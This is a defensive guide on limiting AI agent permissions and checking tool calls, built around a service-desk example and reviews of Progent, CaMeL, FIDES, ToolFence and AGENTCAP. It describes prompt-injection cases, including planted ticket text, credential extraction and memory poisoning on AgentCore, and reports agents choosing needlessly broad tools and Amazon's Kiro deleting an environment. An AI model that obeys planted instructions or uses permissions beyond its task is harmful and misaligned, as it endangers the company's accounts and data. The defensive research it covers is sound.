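It is simplest for the agent to act under its own authority, and this works at night when nobody is signed in. But anyone who can send the agent text can then try to make it use that authority for them. At the example company, that means 2,000 employees and every outsider who emails the desk.

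If the agent runs with the manager's permissions, it can do only what the manager could do, and its actions are logged under a person's name. This offers little protection when someone with broad permissions runs the agent on text written by a stranger, as in the first ServiceNow case.

An agent can be limited to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take, so that neither can use the other's extra permissions. Suppose an administrator who may assign roles asks an agent that may not to summarize the week's tickets. An instruction hidden in one of the tickets can't make the agent assign a role. Similarly, an employee who isn't permitted to open the payroll folder can't get it through the agent, even if the agent can open it for someone else. This limit is probably the best default for anything that users could do for themselves.

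This works less well for a service desk. The finance manager has no permission to create accounts, so for that action the overlap is empty. The company can fix this by giving managers the right to *request* accounts for their own departments. The agent then creates an account only if it may create accounts and the requester may ask for one. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 employees hold that right. A ticket from any of the other 1,850 can't lead to a new account, however persuasive it is. But if one of the 150 pastes a stranger's email into a ticket, that email could still cause the agent to create an account. Somebody also has to keep the list of approved requesters up to date.

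The systems behind the agent also need to identify the user. Okta's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* recommends token exchange, in which the agent swaps one token for another as it moves between systems, and each new token carries cryptographic proof of which user the agent is acting for. An emailed ticket has no signed-in user, so the safe course is to give its sender no authority and have an employee take over the request.

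### An identity for each agent

If an agent borrows a developer's account, or shares one with other programs, the company can't cut the agent off without stopping everything else that uses the account, and it can't tell from the log which program made a change. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems, but the company then has more identities to manage.

Okta advises companies to register every agent with a unique identifier, a named owner and a documented purpose. It also advises them to treat IT agents like employees, giving each a standard set of permissions at the start, reviewing its access on a schedule and removing that access when the agent is retired. Okta sells software for this, but a company with three agents could keep the register in a spreadsheet. The documented purpose is the most useful part because a reviewer needs it to judge whether a permission is unnecessary.

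The large vendors have mostly fitted agents into the permission systems they already had. On AWS, an agent acts through a role that the platform attaches to it. On Google Cloud, an automated workflow that runs an agent can act as a service account, the ordinary identity for software. Microsoft has a separate type of identity for agents, Entra Agent ID, in the same directory as a company's employees. A company can therefore review agents with tools its staff already know. But giving an agent its own identity doesn't limit what it can do unless its permissions are also narrow.

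### Separating agents that read from agents that change accounts

Only about one ticket in sixty calls for a new account, so the company can split the service-desk agent in two. One agent reads the tickets and has no permissions in the identity provider. When a ticket calls for an account, that agent fills in a form, and a second agent that never sees the ticket acts on the form.

This works only if the form is strict. If it has a box for "additional notes", the attacker's text can reach the second agent through that box. A stricter form might have only a choice of five request types, none of which grants administrator rights, and a field for the number of an approved HR record. If 50 such records are waiting, a hijacked reading agent can submit only 250 different requests. Some of those could still be false, and the second agent would carry them out, but none would make someone an administrator.

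Much of the case against splitting the agent in two is about flexibility. A form with five request types can't handle a sixth, so a person has to deal with unusual requests. Two agents also cost more to run and maintain than one. But a form that strict may not need a second language model, since an ordinary program can act on it. A program seems better wherever possible, because it doesn't treat data as instructions.

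Splitting also fails if the agents can pass permissions to each other. Okta describes help-desk agents that start sub-agents to check several systems at once, each of which inherits the parent's elevated privileges. An owner who has separated reading from acting should make sure the reading agent can't start or recruit an agent with more permissions than it has.

### Narrowing by action, object, amount and time

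Removing an action altogether usually reduces the risk of hijacking the most, as the earlier comparison of an agent with and without the role tool showed. It is also the most inconvenient restriction, because a person then has to do the work.

Limits on **objects** restrict which accounts, roles or servers an action may touch. They let the agent keep a useful action while protecting administrator accounts. The limit should refer to the administrator role rather than list accounts by name, because a new administrator would have no protection until someone updated the list.

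Limits on how many changes an agent can make are useful against damage that builds up through repetition. In Zenity's demonstration, a Salesforce assistant overwrote every customer's email address. A limit of 20 contact changes an hour would have left most of the addresses intact. It wouldn't help when the agent can grant administrator roles, because an attacker needs only one.

A limit on **time** gives the agent a permission for a single task and then withdraws it. If each of the five account tickets takes two minutes, the agent needs permission to create accounts for ten minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 2%. Software outside the model has to decide when to grant the permission, since a hijacked agent would ask for it. Short-lived tokens are a cruder version, since they limit only how long an attacker can use a stolen token.

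### The service-desk agent before and after

Before the company applies these limits, its agent can change all 2,000 accounts and assign any role. Afterwards, it can create at most ten unprivileged accounts a day from approved HR records and can't assign roles.

| Limit | Before | After | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Create, change and delete accounts, reset passwords, assign roles | Create accounts | Create an account that nobody has asked for yet |
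| Object | All 2,000 accounts, including the twelve administrators, and every role | New accounts without privileges, each matching an approved and unused HR record | Choose which approved starters get accounts early |
| Amount | No limit | Ten a day | Use up the day's ten, so that genuine starters wait |
| Time | Always | Only while it handles an account request | Act during that request; any account it creates remains |

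An ordinary role in the identity provider may not be able to enforce a limit such as "ten accounts a day, each from an approved record". The company can instead give the permission to create accounts to a small program between the agent and the identity provider. The agent can only call this program with a record number, and the program looks up the record in the HR system and counts the accounts created that day. Neither the agent nor the people who write tickets can be allowed to edit the HR system, or an attacker could add a false record and then request an account for it.

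The remaining risk depends heavily on where the program sends the new account's first password. If it goes to the contact in the HR record, a hijacker can only open accounts early for people about to join. If it goes back to the agent, the hijacker can have the agent email it out, and could hold ten ordinary staff accounts by the end of the first day. That is far less harmful than holding one administrator account, but the hijacker could still read everything that ordinary staff can open.

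These limits also don't restrict the agent's other tools. A hijacker could still have it ask all twelve administrators to approve a sign-in, which by the earlier estimate has about a 46% chance of fooling at least one. If the agent can still mark a ticket as approved, and other software assigns roles based on that mark, the attacker can again get an administrator role. The company has to block that route too before it can consider the 1,000,000 loss unlikely.

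The limits will sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose an agent may create ten accounts a day. If the number of new starters varies at random around five a day, more than ten will need accounts on about 1.4% of days, or three or four working days a year. In practice the limit would be exceeded more often, because people tend to start on the first Monday of the month. On those days a person would have to raise the limit or create the remaining accounts.

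The company had also wanted its agent to assign ordinary roles. The identity provider can do most of this by giving each new account the access that goes with the department in its HR record. However, anyone who can edit the department field can then grant that access. Staff assign whatever the rule doesn't cover, at a cost of at most 3,125 a year. Password resets move to a self-service page that requires a second sign-in step. Employees who have lost both their password and their phone need help from a person, and they will probably wait longer than before.

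### A default role that reached every agent on AWS

Two disclosures from 2026 show how much the same choices matter in the cloud, where an identity can often reach other identities.

In October, Zenity announced a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. A single prompt could give an attacker control of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who could chat with one publicly reachable agent could get it to reveal the temporary credentials for its role. Zenity's researchers, who had built the exposed agent themselves, then used the credentials from their own computer, so they no longer needed to fool an agent after the first message.

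AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which should keep agents apart. But the role that AWS attached by default covered every AgentCore resource in the region. The last column here is a judgement about what a service-desk agent would need:

| What the default role permitted | What the researchers could do with it | Would a service-desk agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the region's log groups | Find every agent and its memory | No |
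| Download the stored software of all agents | Read their source code and anything else packed with it | Only its own |
| Call any agent | Use internal agents that were never meant to be public | Only agents named in its design |
| Read conversations | Read the private chats of all users | Only its own |
| Write and delete conversation records | Alter the history and long-term memory of other agents | Only its own |
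| Fetch stored keys and secrets | Obtain access to connected services | Only for services it uses |

Permission to write to memory is the most worrying. The researchers planted entries in other agents' long-term memory that made those agents fetch and follow instructions from an address the researchers controlled. Cornelißen points out that poisoned memory remains after stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours. An employee would keep talking to what looked like the company's usual agent.

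Zenity reported the access to credentials on December 25, 2025, and the broad role on January 12. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to extract from newly deployed agents, but the role's permissions had not changed when Zenity checked on June 22. By September 29, AWS had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and use the secrets store, and had narrowed others, though Zenity doesn't know exactly when. A company that set up agents before September 29 should still check their roles, since a new default doesn't necessarily change existing roles.

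AWS disputes that there was a vulnerability and described the research as showing "expected and documented behavior". ServiceNow gave a similar answer about its agents. Both are right in the narrow sense that a customer could always have written a more restrictive role, which Cornelißen notes would have confined the damage to the one agent. But AWS eventually removed the permissions, which suggests that ordinary agents could work without them.

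### A setup script that granted too much on Google Cloud

Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how an attacker could start with a public GitHub issue on Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, and gain Editor rights on a Google Cloud project. Editor is a built-in role that lets its holder change or delete most of a project's contents.

As in the Cline case, the route began with an automated agent that read issues from strangers and could run commands. A list meant to restrict the agent's tools didn't work properly, and the machine running the workflow held a readable credential file for the workflow's service account. The only remaining limit was the account's permissions, which were too broad. The account could impersonate other service accounts and use their permissions to gain Editor rights.

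Google replied that the project in the demonstration was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI issues, so Pillar Security's route gave access to very little of value. Limiting which resources the agent could act on worked here, because if a project is used only for sorting issues, a hijacker with Editor rights can damage nothing else.

Pillar Security traced the impersonation permission to the setup instructions that Google provides with its official tool for running Gemini CLI in GitHub workflows. A customer who followed them in a project containing production servers would have granted the same permission with no sandbox around it. Any company that used this setup should check which accounts its service account can impersonate and remove any access the workflow doesn't need.

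### Limits for the service desk's cloud tool

The service-desk agent creates servers when employees ask for somewhere to test software. Suppose that at first it can create any kind of server in the company's main cloud account and attach any role to it. A hijacker could then make it create a server with an administrator's role and use that role's permissions to get around the precautions taken over accounts.

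The most important change is to remove the agent's permission to attach roles or impersonate other identities. The company then moves test servers to a separate cloud account that holds nothing else. The agent can create up to three small servers a day there from an approved template, and each server deletes itself after seven days. If a server costs 10 a day, a hijacker who uses the full quota can keep 21 running for 210 a day, or at most 6,300 over a month if nobody notices. They could also use those servers to send spam or attack other companies, which might cost much more than the bill.

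Employees will dislike the seven-day limit the first time it deletes something they wanted. An email warning on the sixth day and a button that lets employees, but not the agent, extend the server would deal with most complaints.

### Do agents choose the smaller tool?

An owner who leaves the broad tools in place avoids this work but relies on the agent to use a narrow tool when one is enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do so.

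The researchers gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, business and cloud infrastructure. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. Two models, one of which was also among the eleven, checked this, and human reviewers then checked it again. When a model called a narrow tool, the simulation could return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The model had up to five turns. The researchers counted a task against the model if it used a broad tool while a suitable narrow one was still untried.

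Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The worst, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, did it in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rates for infrastructure tasks, and for tasks where the broad tool needed administrator-level authority, are the most relevant to a service desk:

| Model | Infrastructure tasks | Tasks where the broad tool needed elevated authority |
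|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.3% | 83.5% |

The better models used broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. The scoring is a little harsh, because after two narrow tools fail there is some reason to expect the third to fail too, and nobody had forbidden the model to use the broad ones. Still, few owners would want an agent to use administrator rights because of a bad connection.

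Telling the models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating helped, but the effect weakened after errors. General safety training didn't reliably help. One method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this habit worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of such tools from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks with little loss of general ability.

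The study by Yang and colleagues is good evidence that an owner shouldn't rely on a model to leave excess permissions unused. Withholding a broad tool prevents the agent from choosing it. The study used simulated tools and no attacker, and developers have since replaced several of the models, so it doesn't show how often a current service-desk agent would overreach, and it isn't evidence about hijacking itself.

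### Why permissions stay too broad

Least privilege has been standard advice since the 1970s, yet people often give new agents more access than they need. This is partly because a permission that is too narrow breaks something on the first day and someone complains, while one that is too broad causes no trouble until an attack or accident, perhaps years later.

The person granting access is usually in a hurry. Okta describes developers who approve every permission request because the agent can't run without the permissions and the prompts arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. These developers grant "admin-level access they'd never give a human contractor". Agents also tend to keep access after they stop needing it. Okta's example is an agent set up for quarterly accounts that keeps its payment credentials all year.

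Default permissions make this worse because they apply to everyone who doesn't check them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately examined AgentCore's starter toolkit and found that it simplified setup by creating the agent's role automatically, at significant risk to security. AWS now states in its documentation that these automatic roles are for development and testing, according to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*. However, trial versions often go into production without anyone reviewing their permissions.

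Vendors can reasonably defend broad default permissions because they can't know what each customer's agent will need, and a default that blocks the first experiment may drive customers away. This justifies broad access to an agent's own resources much better than access to another agent's conversations, which few first experiments require.

Unpredictable tasks are the hardest problem, because companies choose language models for work that nobody can specify in advance. One common remedy is to run the agent for a while, record which permissions it uses and remove the rest. If a task comes up on one day a year, a 30-day trial has about an 8% chance of including it. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the record will also include broad tools that the agent used but did not need, so someone has to check whether narrower tools would have worked.

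Even a company that sells access controls can give an agent broader permissions than it intended. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* covers a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused the outage by deleting and recreating a working environment. The outage affected a single AWS service, which shows customers their costs, in one of two regions in mainland China. No attacker was involved. LeadDev reports that Amazon blamed user error and said the agent had broader permissions than engineers expected. Amazon offered this as a defence of the AI, which may be sound, but it also supports checking an agent's permissions before the agent uses them. PC Gamer reports that Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

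### Permissions that are dangerous only together

Narrowing permissions one at a time can still leave a dangerous combination. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Skyhawk started with low-privilege access and took control of a company's entire AWS organisation. The company had already limited each identity to the permissions it needed. Skyhawk says its tool found a chain of permissions, each valid and deliberately granted, that together led to full control. The report deserves some caution because it relies on a vendor's account of its own product and the tested company is unnamed. But the Google Cloud case worked in much the same way, as one account's power came from the accounts it could impersonate.

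After narrowing the permissions, the owner should list every identity that the agent can create, change or act as, then do the same for each of those identities. This might take an afternoon for the service-desk agent, but a company with thousands of roles needs software to do it. Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, says that an AWS system called Greenlight uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out what a set of rules can ever permit. It could in principle prove that no chain of permissions leads from the service-desk agent to an administrator role, but it couldn't establish whether anyone had asked for an account that the agent created.

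## Checking each action against the task in hand

Narrow permissions limit which tools the agent can use, but they stay the same from one ticket to the next. Suppose the service-desk agent closes a ticket about payroll access and emails the result. It is allowed to email any address, because suppliers file tickets too. If a planted comment makes it send that email to a stranger, the agent is still using the right tool within its permissions, but the recipient is wrong.

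In what *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls within-tool hijacking, the attacker leaves the agent's choice of tool alone and changes an important argument, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address. The researchers tried increasingly strict checks on 285 proposed tool calls that no user had authorised. Checking only the tool stopped 31, and checking where the arguments came from stopped 23 more. Another 226 were stopped because they came at the wrong stage of the task or reused a permission the agent had already used. The researchers had added many of those 226 themselves, so the counts don't show how common each kind of attack is, but they do show how much a list of allowed tools can miss.

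### Why the decision belongs outside the model

A per-call check determines, at each tool call, whether the action and its arguments are allowed for the current task. Surapani and colleagues place the decision there because it can then take into account the user, the tool, the arguments and the source of the request together.

The company could have the agent's own model or a second model make this decision, but an attacker who can fool one model with a piece of text can try to fool the other. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of twelve defences that trained models to resist planted instructions or screened text for them. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but when attackers tailored new attacks to each one, they succeeded more than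 90% of the time against most of them. Planted text can't fool a program that compares a recipient with the address on the ticket, because the program doesn't interpret the text.

A second model can still check calls fairly well. In one of the ToolFence tests, a model that judged every call cut the attack success rate from 45.4% to 7.0%, but tasks took 3.6 times as long. ToolFence, which uses fixed rules for most calls, reached 5.1% and took 1.8 times as long. The difference in security is small, so the better arguments for fixed rules are that they are faster and that people can read them to work out what they will allow. A fixed rule also gives the same answer every time, which is a disadvantage if the rule is wrong.

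### Written rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to post a summary of recent emails to their own Slack account. The rules might let the agent read the last 20 emails and send a Slack message only to that user. If a malicious instruction in an email causes the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule matches the call, so Progent blocks it. The agent receives an error and can carry on with the summary.

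Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before it reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A logic program then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. If not, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

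With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Progent also fits around an existing agent without changes to its code, so it is much easier to try than a design that replaces the agent.

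Progent relies on an honest user request, a competent drafting model and a careful approver. It can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs.

A later test by Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe found much greater drawbacks. They ran Progent on part of AgentDojo, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A stronger model would probably write better rules. An attack aimed at the model that drafts the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That low rate is mildly encouraging, but the attack's disguise may also have made the agent less likely to follow the planted instruction.

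### Tracking where each value came from

A rule can specify the right recipient only if someone knows in advance who that is. Another approach is to record where each value came from and refuse important actions that depend on untrusted text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other has no tools and extracts values, such as a name or a date, from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as isolating control flow (the agent's sequence of steps) from data flow (the text it handles).

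Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise a ticket and send the summary to their manager. CaMeL fixes the three steps (read, summarise, send) before either model has seen the ticket. A planted comment could make the summary misleading, but it couldn't add a recipient or a fourth step.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and used nearly three times as much text. None of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded, but its developers found that private information could still leak indirectly, for instance when an attacker triggers an error.

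*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Once the main model has read untrusted text, FIDES treats anything it proposes as untrusted too and blocks it from taking consequential actions. This rule alone would stop most useful work as soon as the agent opened an email, so FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. To get information about them, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no or to one item from a fixed list. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but such a restricted answer leaves little room for new instructions.

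With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent and none against FIDES. Hiding text in variables without enforcing the policies still let 21 attacks succeed. The basic agent completed between 70% and 99% of tasks in AgentDojo's four settings, while FIDES completed between 41% and 59%. Using a better model recovered some of this loss. In the travel setting, for example, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

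Many of the remaining failures happened because FIDES worked as designed. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but FIDES is meant to stop untrusted files from directing the agent's actions. A service desk has the same problem with tickets, which are untrusted but contain the requests the agent is supposed to carry out.

The FIDES test also made labelling easier than it would be at a company. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where every attack would arrive. A company has to make that judgement for every field in its ticketing system. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this step. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted is safer, though this will block more legitimate work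 until someone completes the labels.

### Permissions that last for one task

The company in the previous section let its agent create accounts only while handling an account request. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and issues a separate permission for each call.

The agent first names the tool, the arguments and the purpose of the call. A program outside the model then checks, among other things, that the company allows the tool for that purpose, that any required earlier steps are done and that sensitive arguments come from a trusted source. If every check passes, the program issues a signed token. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money works only once, expires after 30 seconds and requires the agent to have checked the balance first. A second program inspects the token just before the call runs.

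The stated purpose comes from the model, so a hijacked agent can state a false one. Protection against a changed recipient therefore depends on checking where the recipient came from. This check rejects an account number that appears only in an untrusted document but accepts one that the user also supplied. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the system can't correct a policy that trusts the wrong source.

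They tested it on 949 AgentDojo attacks and on 1,054 from InjecAgent, an older collection of simpler cases. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either. Across the tests, the defence lowered the share of tasks that agents completed under attack by at most 4.18 percentage points. The researchers ran each test only once. They also wrote the policies for the benchmark's own tools, so a company's first attempt may not work as well.

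The system keeps a trust score for each agent and reduces it by 30% every time it refuses a call. By default, an agent loses all its permissions after three refusals in quick succession. This limits an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker could use it to shut down a service desk by submitting three crude tickets. It would be better to suspend work on the suspicious ticket and let the agent continue with the others.

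Task-limited permissions can help even when the model follows the planted instruction. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad permissions with task-limited ones on six AgentDojo tasks, using a very small model. The limited permissions lowered the attack success rate by 58 percentage points under one way of sampling the runs and by 33 points under another. The effect is large, but the evidence for its exact size is weak because the agent never reached the planted text in one of the six tasks.

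### Fixed rules, with a model for the exceptions

ToolFence combines most of these ideas. A model reads the user's request and tool descriptions that the company has reviewed, then drafts a list of permitted calls. Each entry specifies the tool, how many times the agent may use it, and either the exact value of each sensitive argument or the source it must come from. For a payment, the recipient might have to come from the bill that the user named. A fixed program then checks every call against the list.

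If the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model reviews it. An approval adds a permission for that task only, and the agent must then propose the call again so that the fixed program can check it. Text from a tool can supply a value, such as the recipient on the bill, but can never create a permission. ToolFence stores the general form of approved calls without their values, which roughly halves the number of reviews.

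Li and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks. These are the results with Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent:

| Benchmark | Main kind of attack | Attack success, without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in emails, files and web pages | 21.2%, 0% | 55.2%, 62.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | Instructions in tool results and in the agent's memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 46.3%, 48.4% |
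| MCPTox | Instructions in the descriptions of tools | 38.1%, 6.1% | 43.4%, 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many records | 76.3%, 29.4% | 35.1%, 50.3% |

When under attack, agents completed more tasks with ToolFence because fewer attacks distracted them. With no attack, ToolFence reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

Removing only ToolFence's checks on argument values raised the success rate of attacks on a Llama model from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing only the reviewing model barely changed security, but the agent then completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence. The reviewer therefore mainly helps the agent complete legitimate work that the first draft of the rules left out.

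The reviewer is also a weak point. In AgentLAB, an attacker plants several harmless-looking records that together make the harmful action look necessary, and the reviewer sometimes grants too much. Even so, ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested there. A ticket with a long comment history gives an attacker a similar opportunity to plant misleading comments.

ToolFence adds much less time than CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average task took 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. ToolFence's developers ran this comparison, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that data-tracking methods add substantial running time. At 300 tickets a day of similar length, ToolFence would add about 20 minutes of processing and CaMeL about six hours. Few employees would notice either delay on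 a ticket they expected to wait for. Lost tasks are a more serious problem, because a person then has to do the work.

### What AgentDojo leaves untested

Most of these results come from AgentDojo, where an agent can usually plan its work before it reads anything. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built 60 tasks that all require such changes, set in online shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. Each task contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

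The table shows how many tasks agents completed with no attack under way:

| Agent's model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 3% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, because it fixes its program of steps before the agent discovers that it needs another step. Progent can add steps, but when the agent had more tools to choose from, its rules gradually blocked the tools the task needed. The test is deliberately severe, and both defences would probably do better at a service desk, where some jobs, such as creating an account, take much the same steps every time. The steps for diagnosing why someone's laptop won't connect to the network vary from case to case.

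AgentDojo also includes no identity provider or cloud account. One of its banking tasks is to change a password, but an agent that manages accounts for 2,000 people has to handle roles, groups, approval fields and permissions inherited by new servers. A defence that stops every attack in AgentDojo might still allow a server to be created with an administrator's role attached.

The most important difference for a service desk is that an attacker may write the request, which is the ticket. In AgentDojo, a trusted user sets the task and the attacker can write only in the data. Progent, CaMeL and ToolFence all depend on this, since each uses a model to draft rules or a plan from the user's request. An attacker who writes the ticket can therefore influence the rules or plan. To prevent this, the company needs to base its rules on something the ticket's author can't change, such as an HR record.

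### A rule for creating accounts

The example company already has a small program between its agent and the identity provider, and this is a good place for a per-call check. Suppose the agent now gives the program a name, an HR record number and a group, because some new starters need a group that doesn't follow from their department. In plain pseudocode, the check is:

```
When the agent asks to create an account
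with a name, a record number and a group:

    find the HR record with that number
    if there is no such record, or HR has not approved it: refuse
    if the record already has an account:                  refuse
    if the name differs from the name in the record:       refuse
    if the group is not on the fixed list:                 refuse
    if today's count has reached 10:                       refuse

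    create the account in that group
    mark the record as used
    add 1 to today's count
    send the first password to the contact in the record
```

The fixed list contains ordinary groups such as Finance, Sales and Warehouse, and no group with administrator rights. Three requests show what the check can and can't do:

| What happened | What the agent asks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The finance manager requests an account for the new analyst | The analyst's name and record, in the Finance group | Passes |
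| A planted comment tells the agent to create an administrator under a false name | A false name with the analyst's record, in the Administrators group | Fails on the name |
| A warehouse worker who starts next month emails the desk, with planted text asking for access to Finance | The worker's own name and record, in the Finance group | Passes |

In the second request, using the analyst's real name wouldn't help the attacker, because the Administrators group isn't on the list.

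The third request is a hijack that gets through. The worker is a real new starter, HR has approved the record, and Finance is on the list because analysts need it. The program creates the account and sends the password to the worker, who can now open the finance team's files.

The company can block this by adding a table of the groups each department may have and refusing any group not listed for the department in the record. The worker could then get only a Warehouse group account before the start date, which is much less harmful. Comparing today's date with the start date would prevent that too. But each new check stops only a case that somebody has thought of, and none shows that a manager wanted the account.

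ToolFence has a similar gap. All five unauthorised calls that passed its strictest check came from one task, in which the user's request included the attacker's account number, presented as a new landlord's. The number came from the user, so checking its source couldn't help.

The program also has to check and increase the daily count in a single step. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both pass the check when the count is nine and create a tenth and an eleventh account. ToolFence avoids this by reserving one use of a permission before it runs the call.

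A shorter rule, that the agent may write only to the address of the person who filed the ticket, would stop the misdirected email about payroll access. It wouldn't help if the attacker had filed the ticket, as in the Jira demonstration, so the company also needs a rule on what the agent may put in a reply to an outsider.

### Are the rules worth writing?

Writing rules by hand takes time and can introduce mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this because its guarantees are only as good as its rules. Suresh and Gao include a tool that finds some of these mistakes by checking a policy before anyone uses it. The tool reports rules that make a legitimate task impossible and dangerous combinations of permissions.

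The work is manageable if the company starts with its most dangerous tools. A tool that only edits harmless ticket fields may not need its own rule. The account rule has five conditions, and much of the effort is in connecting the program to the HR system. If the name on the ticket differs from the name in the HR record for one new starter in 25, the program will wrongly refuse about one account a week, which a person can correct in a few minutes.

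Letting a model write the rules saves this effort but introduces errors. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured these errors on tasks at an invented company with 15 possible permissions. A small model trained for the purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of 100 test tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. At 300 tickets a day, the first model would withhold a necessary permission on 63 tickets and the second on 33. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary, but no tested setting met both conditions.

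Even imperfect drafts can remove a lot of unnecessary access. Noyan weighted each permission by its danger and found that limits based on a person's department removed 28% of the weighted total. Adding the small model's limits for each task raised that to 84%. Both figures include permissions removed by mistake. Noyan also warns that a poisoned task description will lead the model to grant too much access.

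A sensible compromise is to have people write the outer limits and let a model narrow them for each task. A bad draft from the model could then delay a ticket or leave some unnecessary access in place, but it couldn't put anyone in the Administrators group. Progent supports this through fixed rules that its drafting model can't override. In IntentCap, described in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a model also drafts short-lived permissions, and a fixed program checks them before any action takes effect.

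Open-ended tasks are the hardest to cover, because the agent has to read untrusted text to find out what to do. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and adds any meeting proposed in it to the calendar. They consider which of these tasks can be secured to be the deepest open problem in the field. ToolFence's reviewing model helps but can approve too much, and asking a person every time is slow and tiring.

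A company can let the agent act only on requests that fit a written rule and have it suggest an answer to the rest. Suppose 240 of the 300 daily tickets fit a rule. The agent could handle those, and staff would carry out any changes for the other 60. This saves less work than letting the agent handle everything, but a hijack hidden in one of those 60 tickets couldn't change anything unless a member of staff acted on the agent's suggestion.

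## Approving, logging and undoing the actions that remain

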